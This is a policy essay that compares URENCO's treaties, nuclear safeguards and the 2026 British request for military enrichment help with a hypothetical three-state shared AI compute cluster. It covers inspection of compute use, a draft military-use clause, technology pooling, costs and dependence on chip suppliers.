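The founders probably left room for military uses other than weapons on purpose. Britain had been running nuclear submarines since 1963, and the preamble to URENCO's founding treaty refers to enriched uranium "for purposes other than the manufacture of nuclear weapons", which is wider than civil use. The governments wrote a stricter rule into the Treaty of Washington, which covers the American plant and allows only peaceful use.

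### Inspecting a plant without seeing the machines

Article VII requires "appropriate safeguards procedures" to check that members keep the promises in Article VI. Inspectors therefore have to detect bomb-making, which is a narrower task than confirming that all the uranium goes to power stations. The German government told the Bundestag in March 2026 that the IAEA inspects all four URENCO sites. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, also checks Gronau and Almelo, and the national regulators check Capenhurst and Eunice. Euratom also inspected Capenhurst until Britain left it as part of Brexit.

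Inspectors do much of their work away from the centrifuges. Uranium enters and leaves the plant in steel cylinders. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment of the contents from the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off. The amount of uranium going in should equal the amount coming out plus whatever is still in the plant.

A large enrichment plant needs more than good accounts, because small measurement errors can amount to a lot of uranium. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of 4 percent fuel in a year, using about 580 tonnes of SWU, should receive about 813.5 tonnes of natural uranium and send out 713.5 tonnes of tails. The feed contains about 5.8 tonnes of uranium-235. If the measurements are accurate to 0.2 percent, which the IAEA treats as normal for an enrichment plant, the accounts could be out by about 12 kilograms of uranium-235. At Gronau's full permitted capacity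 of 4,500 tonnes of SWU, the error would be about 90 kilograms. That much uranium-235 in the form of reactor fuel would be enough to make about three bombs.

The accounts also fail if the operator brings in undeclared uranium or secretly reconnects some cascades to reach a higher enrichment. To detect this, inspectors have to enter the cascade halls and look at the pipes, but the owners of the technology didn't want outsiders near their centrifuges.

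Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United States, Japan and Australia settled the inspection terms with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983. Inspectors would make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls each year, between four and twelve for a plant of up to 1,000 tonnes of SWU a year, and the operator would have to let them in within two hours. That gave the operator time to cover sensitive equipment but not to undo changes to the piping, since the shortest estimate for reconnecting a plant, in the Princeton report by Habib and colleagues, is about two weeks.

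The compromise is clever, but a quick cheat might still slip between visits. Suppose an operator runs reconnected cascades for two weeks and then restores them. If inspectors come on 12 random days in the year, the chance that at least one visit falls within those two weeks is:

1 − (1 − 14/365)¹² ≈ 37 percent

Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces inside plants with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories. A few particles can reveal that a plant has made highly enriched uranium, even if the operator has since removed it. Inspectors found such particles in Iran in 2003, and the IAEA traced most of them to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

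Inspectors will soon have less time to react to misuse at any plant that makes fuel for the newer reactor designs. In February 2026 the UK Government's *Civil nuclear fuel use* committed Britain to fuelling its civil reactors with uranium enriched up to 20 percent. By the SWU formula, uranium at 19.75 percent has already had about 92 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, compared with about three quarters for ordinary fuel. The German government told the Bundestag that it knew of no plans to make the more highly enriched fuel at Gronau or Almelo, and that the IAEA was adapting its methods to it.

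Germany and the Netherlands must accept IAEA inspection of all their civil nuclear material under the NPT, while Britain, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, has offered it voluntarily. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts that studies the control of bomb materials, concludes that Article VII would prevent Britain from taking the Capenhurst plant off the list of inspected sites. But if the plant made military material, Britain could legally withdraw that material from inspection.

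### The British request

On 6 November 2024 the British government announced that it was exploring ways to make its own reactor fuel for defence again. In UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), it promised that the work would be consistent with the NPT and with Britain's voluntary moratorium, in place since 1995, on making fissile material for weapons. On 29 June 2026 URENCO disclosed that the government had formally asked for its help.

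The International Panel on Fissile Materials traces the plan to doubts about American supply. Britain has relied on the United States for highly enriched uranium since 1962, but the United States stopped making it in 1992 and has fuelled its own navy from old stocks. It has no plant that could make more, though it has hired BWXT to build a pilot plant. Like the European power companies of the 1960s, Britain depends on a supplier that might run short.

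On the day of URENCO's announcement, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026) that Britain had reserved the right at URENCO's founding to use URENCO's technology for national defence. The minister said that URENCO therefore had to cooperate and that its involvement was compatible with international law. The cabinet thought the British plan would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies, and declined to comment further on Britain's nuclear programme. According to an accompanying memo, more details could not be made public.

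It is unclear what URENCO will produce. In August the company confirmed to the German newspaper taz that the request concerned the Capenhurst site (Wyputta, *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, 2026). Drimble's *Bijzonder besluit* (2026), a Dutch news item, described the product as low-enriched uranium and the legal basis as an exceptional clause in the Treaty of Almelo, but none of the treaty's seventeen articles contains such a clause. British submarine reactors need weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel, so low-enriched uranium would not be enough by itself. Both descriptions could be right if URENCO supplied low-enriched uranium to a separate military plant that enriched it further, but none of the governments has described such an arrangement.

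### Could the partners refuse?

According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a separate plant seems the most practical option. The panel thinks the partners would be unlikely to let URENCO enrich uranium for military use in its existing plant, because they created the company for commercial work. A plant owned by the British government would be outside both URENCO and the safeguards that Article VII requires. It could use centrifuges from ETC, which URENCO and France's Orano own jointly.

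The Joint Committee's veto would do little to stop this plan, because it covers exports and the sites of URENCO's own installations, not a British state plant in England. Britain could therefore continue unless it voted with its partners against the plan. The International Panel also finds that neither the Joint Committee nor the four-government committee for ETC has explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member.

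The partners could instead act as shareholders and have their representatives in ETC vote against the sale. The International Panel thinks the Treaty of Cardiff's guarantee of equal supply would not help Britain here, because it does not cover a military plant. France is unlikely to object, since its own centrifuge plant already supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors. The Netherlands has in effect agreed. Germany has the least direct influence on company decisions because RWE and E.ON hold the German shares, though this would change if the government bought them. The International Panel also warns that a vote inside the company might receive little public scrutiny.

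Article IV may give the partners a better argument. It forbids a member to use information received under the treaty for anything outside the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". The International Panel concludes that the treaty would not stop Britain from using the shared technology for military purposes, but does not discuss this article. Modern centrifuges come from decades of joint work, so a British military plant would be hard to separate from Dutch and German know-how. Britain could answer that it was buying finished machines rather than using its partners' information, or that its partners had agreed in 1970 to military use. If a written reservation exists, it may be the agreement Article IV requires.

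Article III also makes the Dutch claim that URENCO must cooperate easier to understand. The company's duty to fill members' orders isn't limited to civil customers. The British defence ministry could arguably place an order as a power company would and, by paying for the new capacity, oblige URENCO to fill it. But Berendsen's letter doesn't cite Article III and relies only on the reservation.

Unless the governments publish a written reservation, it is hard to judge whether URENCO really has a duty to help.

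### Germany's position

By July the German government had made no public statement about the request, according to the International Panel. It may still have been deciding, or preferred to avoid the subject. In an undated paper, its environment ministry, the Bundesumweltministerium, calls URENCO's ownership by three nations an international model for non-proliferation. That description would be awkward to defend if the company were helping to fuel British submarines.

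The reported plan to buy the German shares suggests that Berlin will approve the British request. dpa-AFX's *Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Urenco-Anteil kaufen* (2026) attributes the plan to geostrategic reasons, and the government sources in Stenlund's summary describe the company as central to Britain's nuclear deterrent. A government that wanted to keep URENCO civilian probably wouldn't describe its investment this way. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and Berlin could buy the shares without approving the request.

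Matthias Eickhoff, of a German anti-nuclear alliance in the Münsterland region around Gronau, told Wyputta that the purchase would make the government a participant in the nuclear arms race. Dutch anti-nuclear groups claimed in November that URENCO was now also working for American defence, according to Drimble's *Anti-kernenergiebewegingen slaan alarm* (2026). Any such work at the Eunice plant would have to comply with the stricter wording of the Treaty of Washington.

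### Members and outsiders

URENCO is stricter with its customers abroad than with Britain. In 1978 the energy minister Tony Benn told Parliament that all its contracts contained safeguards clauses (Hansard). The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in December 2019 that it allows exports outside the European Union only if the buyer's government guarantees civil use and the material stays under IAEA supervision for as long as it is in that country. Brazil had to negotiate for years over plutonium it had not yet produced, while Britain got a favourable Dutch answer on the day URENCO announced its request.

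There are reasonable grounds for treating them differently. Britain already has nuclear weapons and is a Dutch ally, so helping it does not add a new nuclear power. The treaty's promise not to make uranium for bombs seems to have held for more than fifty years. But URENCO's peaceful reputation also rested on something the treaty does not promise, which is that the company would do only civil work. Many people assumed this, but it depended on Britain having another source of military uranium. Once that source became uncertain, the partners had no agreed procedure for deciding whether the assumption still applied.

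British production of naval fuel may have consequences beyond URENCO. Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT observe moratoriums on making material for weapons, and China is thought to have stopped without promising to. France and Russia also make naval fuel, but neither uses weapons-grade uranium for it. If Britain does use weapons-grade uranium, the International Panel argues, it will have to prove that none of it goes into warheads. Inspectors can't establish this by measuring enrichment alone, because uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235 can be used in either a submarine or a bomb.

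Low-enriched uranium can contribute to weapons even when an inspector who measured it would find nothing unusual. *Militärische Interessen* (2026), from the campaign blog umweltFAIRaendern, points out that the United States uses civil power reactors to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, and that some of the reactors' fuel may have come from URENCO.

### What inspectors could check in a shared cluster

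Inspectors would struggle to infer purpose from activity in almost every use of AI, a difficulty that arises only in borderline cases of enrichment. If country A's defence ministry asks the shared model to find faults in the software of a power grid, it may intend to repair its own grid or attack someone else's. The questions and answers could be identical. Judging by how enrichment safeguards work, inspectors would have several useful sources of evidence, but none would directly reveal A's intentions.

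Counting accelerators is the easiest part of inspection. Each one could have a registered number and a fixed place, and inspectors would not have to check all 90,000 to detect a large theft. If someone had removed 900, a random check of 300 places would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty. The check would also show whether a member had secretly added machines. But inspectors could not tell from the count what the accelerators are computing, or what A does with a copy of the model in a data centre elsewhere.

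Job records would show who used the machines, how many they used and for how long. Inspectors could balance these records like uranium accounts, since all 788 million accelerator-hours in a year should appear as jobs, maintenance or idle time. Even a 1 percent gap would be 7.9 million hours. At the rate in the earlier training example, that is enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

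The records are weaker evidence of purpose. A member could label a weapons project as weather research, and retraining an existing model for a military task may take very little computing. A job that ran on a thousand accelerators for a day would use 24,000 accelerator-hours, or about 0.003 percent of the year's capacity. Inspectors who looked only for large or unexplained jobs would miss such a job.

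The members could require a declaration before each large training run, listing the data, the program code, the number of accelerators and the intended use. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matched. This would make it hard to declare one run and carry out another. But even an honest declaration would not determine how a general model is later used, because training on ordinary text and code can make the same model useful to both a hospital and an army.

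Tests of the finished model can show what it is able to do, whatever its developers intended. If it can plan a cyberattack or identify targets in satellite photographs, the partners can decide whether to restrict those abilities before anyone uses them. The tests can't show who will use an ability, and they may miss one that appears only after a member retrains the model. Inspectors would have to repeat the tests on every copy that a member altered, which they can do only if members tell them the copies exist.

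The checks would work better together. A job with a civil label might attract attention if it used military data, ran for a defence contractor and produced a model unusually good at recognising tanks. Inspectors at a centrifuge plant similarly combine accounts, hall visits and dust samples. Privacy would limit this approach, however, because inspectors would need to see the data and questions of officials who might be working on national secrets.

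### Inspectors who stay on site

The members could also let a few inspectors work at the cluster permanently, with much the same access as the operator's own staff. As in the Hexapartite project, the inspectors would need to see things that the owners want to keep secret. But they could notice changes in daily work that an occasional visitor to a centrifuge hall would miss, and keeping their number small would limit the risk of leaks.

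The founding agreement would have to guarantee the inspectors' role, as Article VII does for URENCO's safeguards, so that no member could expel them after an unwelcome finding. It would also have to define their task, because testing whether a model is safe is different from finding out whether a government is using it for military planning. Detecting military use requires access to the questions the government asks the model as well as to the operator's systems.

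A, B and C would also need to agree on what a government could remove from the inspectors' reports. Suppose the inspectors find that A's defence ministry has used three million accelerator-hours to train a model for choosing targets. If A can remove the finding as a military secret, B and C will learn only that a member is keeping something it did secret. A should be able to remove details from the public report, but not from the version that cleared officials in B and C receive. A should not be able to delay that version either, because B and C need to know about a breach while they can still respond.

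### A military-use clause for A, B and C

The British request exposed several gaps at once. The treaty banned one military purpose without mentioning others, it did not clearly cover a separate plant, and a founding reservation that the public had not seen turned out to matter fifty-six years later. A clause for the shared cluster could deal with these points as follows:

1. No member may use the cluster, its models or its training methods for military purposes unless all three governments have agreed in writing. This also applies to copies and altered versions, wherever the member runs them.
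2. Work has a military purpose if it is for armed forces, an intelligence service or a weapons maker. The members may use the models for medical care, disaster relief and the defence of their own computer systems without asking.
3. A member that wants another use must name the user, the task and the computing required. The others have 60 days to answer, and silence means no.
4. The governments must publish the existence and general purpose of every permission. A reservation has no effect unless it appears in the agreement itself.
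5. Inspectors have the same access to permitted military work as to civil work. A member may keep their findings from the public, but not from the other governments.
6. If inspectors report a breach, the other two governments may together suspend the member's access. The member concerned has no vote.
7. A member that leaves remains bound by these rules for everything it received.

The definition of military use relies mostly on who the user is, because identity is easier to establish than intent. An order from a defence ministry would be easy to recognise, as Britain's was. But a ministry could hide its role by putting the work through a civilian ministry or a private company, so inspectors would have to trace the results to the final user.

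The clause would cover a request like Britain's even if A planned to do the work in its own military data centre. If the partners disagreed, A would have to wait for permission, whereas Britain could go ahead unless its partners found a way to stop it. This difference matters more for AI because A could give its generals access to a model in an afternoon, while a military enrichment plant takes years to build, which gives the partners time to object. The operator should therefore also enforce the rule technically, for example by allowing the models to run only with software that all three states have approved.

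A might refuse to join on these terms. Britain might have done the same in 1970 if its partners had insisted on purely civil use, and URENCO would have lost one of its three founders. If A knows that it will want the model for defence, it would be better for point 2 to allow this from the start, up to a limit such as 10 percent of A's share of the computing. That would be about 26 million accelerator-hours a year, enough to run around 3,000 accelerators continuously. B and C could then decide whether to join a partly military project, and their parliaments could debate it before paying.

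## Pooling technology, paying for capacity and depending on suppliers

Before the parliaments of A, B and C paid for a shared cluster, they would want to know what each country was contributing and how soon they would have to pay again. URENCO's founders each brought their own centrifuge technology, and the machines turned out to last for decades. A, B and C would probably have to buy their accelerators from foreign companies and replace them every few years.

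### Licences, royalties and new inventions

Annex I of the Treaty of Almelo has separate rules for inventions that existed before the partnership and those that came out of it. In the text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, owners keep their existing patents and know-how, but each government must do what it can to get the joint companies a free licence to use them within the partnership.

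A free licence alone would have been unfair to the country with the best centrifuge, so the annex added a royalty. An Evaluation Group, with one member from each country, would compare how much each country's technology had contributed to the design of the first joint plant. It would set the royalty as a percentage of the value of the plants built to that design. The Joint Committee would then choose a period, add up the value of the plants firmly committed for construction in that period, and tell the company how much to pay each government.

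The royalty covered only the first design, and only for that period. A country that had contributed more would receive more money, but its vote and its share of the company would stay the same.

Inventions from the joint research belonged to the joint companies, whichever country's engineers made them. An inventor could apply for the patent first but had to hand over the rights within six months. The companies had to license their inventions on reasonable terms to other businesses in the three countries, for uses other than centrifuge enrichment. The governments promised not to challenge one another's patents.

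Article I(4) commits the governments to promoting a single research programme, so that URENCO can keep up with its competitors. Article III(2) covers commercial research that a member wants to do separately. If Britain had wanted to start a new centrifuge programme, it would first have had to offer it to the joint company, which had four months to accept. If the company declined, Britain could go ahead, but it then had to offer the company the results on fair terms and wait up to another four months before using them. This favoured the company, which could turn down a risky project and still acquire the results if it succeeded.

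### Three programmes under one name

When the three programmes came together in 1971, each had worked on centrifuges for more than ten years and was building a pilot plant, according to Chamberlain's 1977 conference paper *The Urenco enrichment plants*. Their machines were quite different. Boureston, in Nuclear Engineering International, describes a German centrifuge, the G-2, with a two-segment rotor and a Dutch one with four segments. A longer rotor separates more uranium but vibrates dangerously at certain speeds, so designers join short tubes with flexible bellows.

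Engineers therefore had to learn how their partners' machines worked. A veteran of the programme told Boureston that the Dutch partner was "in a hurry" to set up the G-2 soon after the treaty, and that this was why A. Q. Khan saw so much of its design. Pooling the technology quickly seems to have made Khan's theft easier.

The companies took much longer to merge. In 1969 Benn told Parliament that one joint company would own and operate the plants. But Bannink writes that URENCO was at first only a joint sales organisation, that a second company, Centec, coordinated the research, and that the plants remained more or less national. This fits with how each host country came to pay for most of its own plant.

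URENCO took ownership of the plants and absorbed Centec only in August 1993, 22 years after its founding. From then on, the Netherlands owned a third of Gronau as well as a third of Almelo. The engineers seem to have merged their work sooner. Boureston attributes the TC-11, an advanced carbon-fibre centrifuge whose design was among those leaked to Iraq in the late 1980s, to URENCO as a whole.

A, B and C could also begin with national sites and merge them later. But if they replaced their chips every two years, they would go through 11 generations in the time URENCO took to merge. They could not train one model for all three states while each ran its own site and research.

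### Pooling the methods of training

Abecassis and colleagues want any AI partnership to protect its members' existing intellectual property and to provide for sharing what they develop together, including trade secrets, but do not specify how. Annex I contains one possible method, although applying it to AI is an inference.

The first difficulty is that governments own few of the methods of training AI models. In 1970 the annex covered existing rights held by just the three governments and six organisations. The best training methods now mostly belong to private companies, which might refuse to license them to a publicly owned competitor. A, B and C would have to buy licences, or require companies to grant them in return for subsidies.

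An evaluation group would also have to decide what each method was worth. Suppose A's method cuts the computing needed for a given model by 20 percent, B's cuts it by 10 percent, and C has none. Together, the two methods reduce it to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent of the original, a saving of 28 percentage points. If the group counts A's method first, A saves 20 points and B saves 8. If it counts B's first, B saves 10 and A saves 18. Averaging the two results gives 19 points to A and 9 to B, so A gets credit for about 68 percent of the saving.

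The cluster would cost €4.5 billion at the €50,000 per accelerator that the EU's gigafactories imply. A 1 percent royalty would come to €45 million, of which A would receive about €30.5 million and B about €14.5 million. The three states fund the cluster equally, so each would in effect pay €15 million of the royalty. A would gain a net €15.5 million, B would roughly break even and C would lose €15 million. C would still get a bargain, since it could use two methods that save more than a quarter of the computing.

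The four-month waiting periods would have to be much shorter. Some open AI models are only three months behind the best closed ones, so a member that waited eight months to use its own discovery might find that competitors had already published something similar. Two weeks for each offer might be enough if the operator's researchers already knew about the work.

### From 350 tonnes to 17,200

When URENCO's first commercial plants opened in 1977, the world needed only about half the enrichment that existing plants could supply. Bannink writes that the company made no profit until 1983, and that the three governments paid for most of its research, construction and operation.

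URENCO's position then improved, partly because centrifuges used much less electricity than the old diffusion plants. The United States had decided to replace its plants with laser enrichment, which failed, and URENCO took over most of the market share that the Americans lost. By the end of 2012 it could supply 16,900 tonnes of SWU a year, as Hibbs and Rengifo report, 48 times the 350 tonnes of its founding programme.

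Growth then stopped. In October 2012 ETC, which makes the centrifuges, announced that it would cut about 1,400 of its 2,000 jobs. As late as 2020, URENCO was planning to shrink by 2030, its chief commercial officer, Laurent Odeh, recalls in World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). URENCO's capacity at the end of 2025 was 17,200 tonnes (*Annual report and accounts 2025*), hardly more than 13 years earlier.

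Odeh attributes the recovery in demand to efforts to cut carbon emissions, the war in Ukraine and the electricity needs of AI data centres. URENCO's order book, the value of its signed contracts, rose from €21.3 billion at the end of 2025 to €27.3 billion in June 2026, according to its *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026). The June figure equals about 13 years of sales at the 2025 revenue of €2.1 billion.

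The company now plans to add 4,600 tonnes of capacity by 2036. The table uses figures from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) and POWER's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*. The amount for Gronau is the total minus the amounts for the other sites.

| Site | Added capacity, tonnes of SWU a year | Timetable |
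|---|---|---|
| Eunice, current expansion | 700 | 2025 to 2027 |
| Eunice, new plant | 2,100 | 2032 to 2036 |
| Almelo, two expansions | 1,500 | From 2027 and 2030 |
| Gronau | 300 | First centrifuges in place by August 2026 |

URENCO can pay for much of this itself. It invested €616 million in 2025 and made a net profit of €249 million. In June 2026 it had €1.1 billion in borrowings but held more cash than debt, according to its *Interim Financial Statements* (2026). It had paid its owners a €150 million dividend in March that year. It has set aside €4.2 billion, largely for disposing of depleted uranium and dismantling old plants.

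The new plant at Eunice will cost several billion dollars, and URENCO is building it without federal money. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy instead awarded $900 million to a subsidiary of France's Orano for a competing plant in Tennessee. URENCO should still benefit a little, because the Tennessee plant will use centrifuges from ETC.

A spokesman told POWER that URENCO has always matched its capacity to its signed long-term contracts. The contracts, some of which run into the 2040s, reassure the owners that customers will pay for a new plant. A shared AI cluster would struggle to get similar commitments, because few customers would promise to use a particular AI service for 15 years. A, B and C could promise to buy the computing themselves, as the EU and participating states will for the gigafactories, but their taxpayers would then bear the risk that a better service appeared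 elsewhere.

### Centrifuges that run for thirty years

Enrichment plants can grow in steps because each cascade can start up independently. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Urenco USA is halfway through its planned expansion* (2026) reports that four new cascades started up at Eunice between May 2025 and March 2026. Together they added 350 tonnes a year of capacity, as much as the whole founding programme. The new plant there will have up to 24 cascades of about the same size. If orders disappeared after the first 12, URENCO could presumably leave out the rest and still have a working plant.

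The machines have also lasted much longer than expected. Mike Peers, the chief nuclear officer at Capenhurst, told Nuclear Engineering International that the company installed its early centrifuges expecting them to run for ten years. The oldest at the site ran from 1982 to 2016. The operator leaves failed machines in place until there are enough of them to justify the work of replacing them. At the start of 2024 URENCO added five years to the expected life of some types of centrifuge.

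Peers estimates that centrifuge performance has improved about tenfold. Boureston gives a larger increase, from 1 SWU a year or less to nearly 100 by 2004, probably because Boureston starts from the earliest models. But enriched uranium from an old centrifuge is still worth as much to a power station as the same amount from a new one.

The centrifuges run for thirty years, which gives the owners plenty of time to recover their money. URENCO has invested about $5 billion at Eunice, which can supply about 4.3 million SWU a year, so each SWU of yearly capacity has cost roughly $1,160. The market price in June 2026 was $200 per SWU. At that price, sales would equal the investment in about six years, not counting the cost of electricity, staff and waste. The real period is longer because some older contracts have lower prices.

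Centrifuges have long lives and operators normally run them continuously at full capacity, so a glut of enrichment can last for many years, as it did after 2012.

### Buying accelerators from abroad

URENCO's founders owned their centrifuge technology, and the company still has a treaty right to centrifuges from ETC. Most states have nothing comparable for AI. They buy accelerators that are designed by American companies, made mostly in Taiwan and subject to American export controls. Abecassis and colleagues accept that computing power in practice means American accelerators, and that their plan depends on continued access to them.

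Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, for example, received American permission to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The permission came with strict conditions on security and reporting, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security monitors whether HUMAIN meets them. The full 35,000 would fill one of the three sites in the hypothetical cluster, with 5,000 left over.

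Close allies of the United States might face fewer conditions. But if A, B and C needed American approval for every large purchase, Washington would have something like a fourth vote in their partnership, without paying for any of it. It could hold up the next delivery if it objected to a new member, or to sharing a model with a country it distrusted. URENCO's founders had a milder version of this problem in 1969, when the Americans took almost a year to decide whether to object to the British centrifuge.

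The need to replace chips frequently makes this dependence worse. A country that lost its supplier of centrifuges could keep its existing plant running for many years. Installed accelerators would also keep working after an export ban, but the model they trained would soon fall behind. A, B and C would therefore need American approval for every new generation of chips.

The partners could reduce the risk of depending on suppliers by agreeing on several years of deliveries at once, buying from more than one chip company and keeping spare parts. They might also have some bargaining power. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing chips, so a partnership that included the Netherlands would have some influence.

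Making their own chips would take A, B and C far longer. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States would cost more than $500 billion over 20 years. A, B and C could more realistically design a chip and pay a Taiwanese factory to make it, but they would then depend on Taiwan and on foreign design software.

### What 90,000 accelerators would cost

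The price of €4.5 billion comes from the EU's plans, but recent contracts offer a rough check. HUMAIN expects to pay about $10 billion for 500 megawatts of systems with chips from AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia, according to SemiAnalysis. That is $20 million per megawatt. Verdict reports that the data-centre company Nscale will supply Microsoft with nearly 104,000 GB300s at a 240-megawatt site in Texas. At the same rate, A, B and C would need:

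90,000 × 240 / 104,000 ≈ 208 megawatts

208 × $20 million ≈ $4.2 billion

This is about €3.6 billion at the exchange rate URENCO used in June 2026. The calculation combines one company's prices with another's power use, and the price may not include the buildings. The EU's figure does include them, so €4.5 billion seems reasonable for the complete cluster.

Each state would pay €1.5 billion, which a medium-sized European country could easily afford. Germany has reportedly set aside €4 billion for its third of URENCO. The cluster would be large for a public system, but not exceptional. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a planned American system, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators.

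The greater problem is how soon the states would have to replace their accelerators. To earn back its €50,000 cost in four years, an accelerator running continuously would have to supply €1.43 worth of computing an hour, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. If it stayed competitive for only two years, it would have to earn €2.85 an hour.

The next cluster would probably also need to be larger. Abecassis and colleagues expect the hardware cost of the leading cluster to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that such projections are unreliable. At that rate, a €4.5 billion cluster built today would need a successor costing about €16 billion after two years or €59 billion after four. URENCO never had to expand this quickly to stay in business.

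A, B and C could spread the cost by replacing one site a year. They would buy 30,000 accelerators annually for about €1.5 billion, or €500 million per state. The newest site would train models, and the older two would run finished ones. But the state with the newest chips could block all training until the next site was ready. The other two would have to trust it for a year at a time, and accept that each new model would be trained on only a third of the cluster.

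The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a dispute over location that delayed the hypothetical cluster by a year could cost its owners over $1 billion.

### Can a smaller budget be enough?

The leading AI companies have far more money. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. At that rate, they could have paid for the hypothetical cluster every four or five days. Their plans for 2026, as listed by Fortune in October, total as much as $740 billion. Not all of this goes to AI, but even a small part would exceed what three medium-sized states could easily spend.

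Other governments are investing more too, which adds to the competition for chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts more national AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the investment it tracks.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership does not have to match American spending. It could train one shared model instead of several national ones and concentrate on research that depends less on scale. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which spent less than the leading companies and produced somewhat worse but comparable models. They also think industries such as health care will pay for AI they can rely on and control, even if it is not the most capable.

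DeepSeek is a doubtful example, since American agencies accuse it of distilling American models. If they are right, some of its savings came from other companies' spending. A, B and C might not want to copy that method, and could lose access if they did. The argument about researchers is also a little optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but these include people who grew up elsewhere and now work in America, and a partnership would have to persuade them to move.

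URENCO's history partly supports the reply. URENCO, a small European company, took most of the American enrichment market because it had a more efficient machine and its larger rival had invested in the wrong replacement for its diffusion plants. A better training method could similarly let a small cluster do the work of a larger one. But URENCO's rivals were running old plants, while the leading AI companies are building new data centers as fast as they can. These companies could also adopt a published training method within months, whereas the United States could not quickly replace its diffusion plants with centrifuges.

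A, B and C would therefore need to decide what they wanted the cluster to do before choosing its size. A model that helps hospitals write reports doesn't have to be the best, and the partnership could probably train one and keep it running for years on €4.5 billion of hardware. A model that has to defend government networks against the newest AI-assisted attacks would soon need replacing. If network defence was the main reason for the partnership, the three parliaments would also have to expect the €16 billion purchase two years later.
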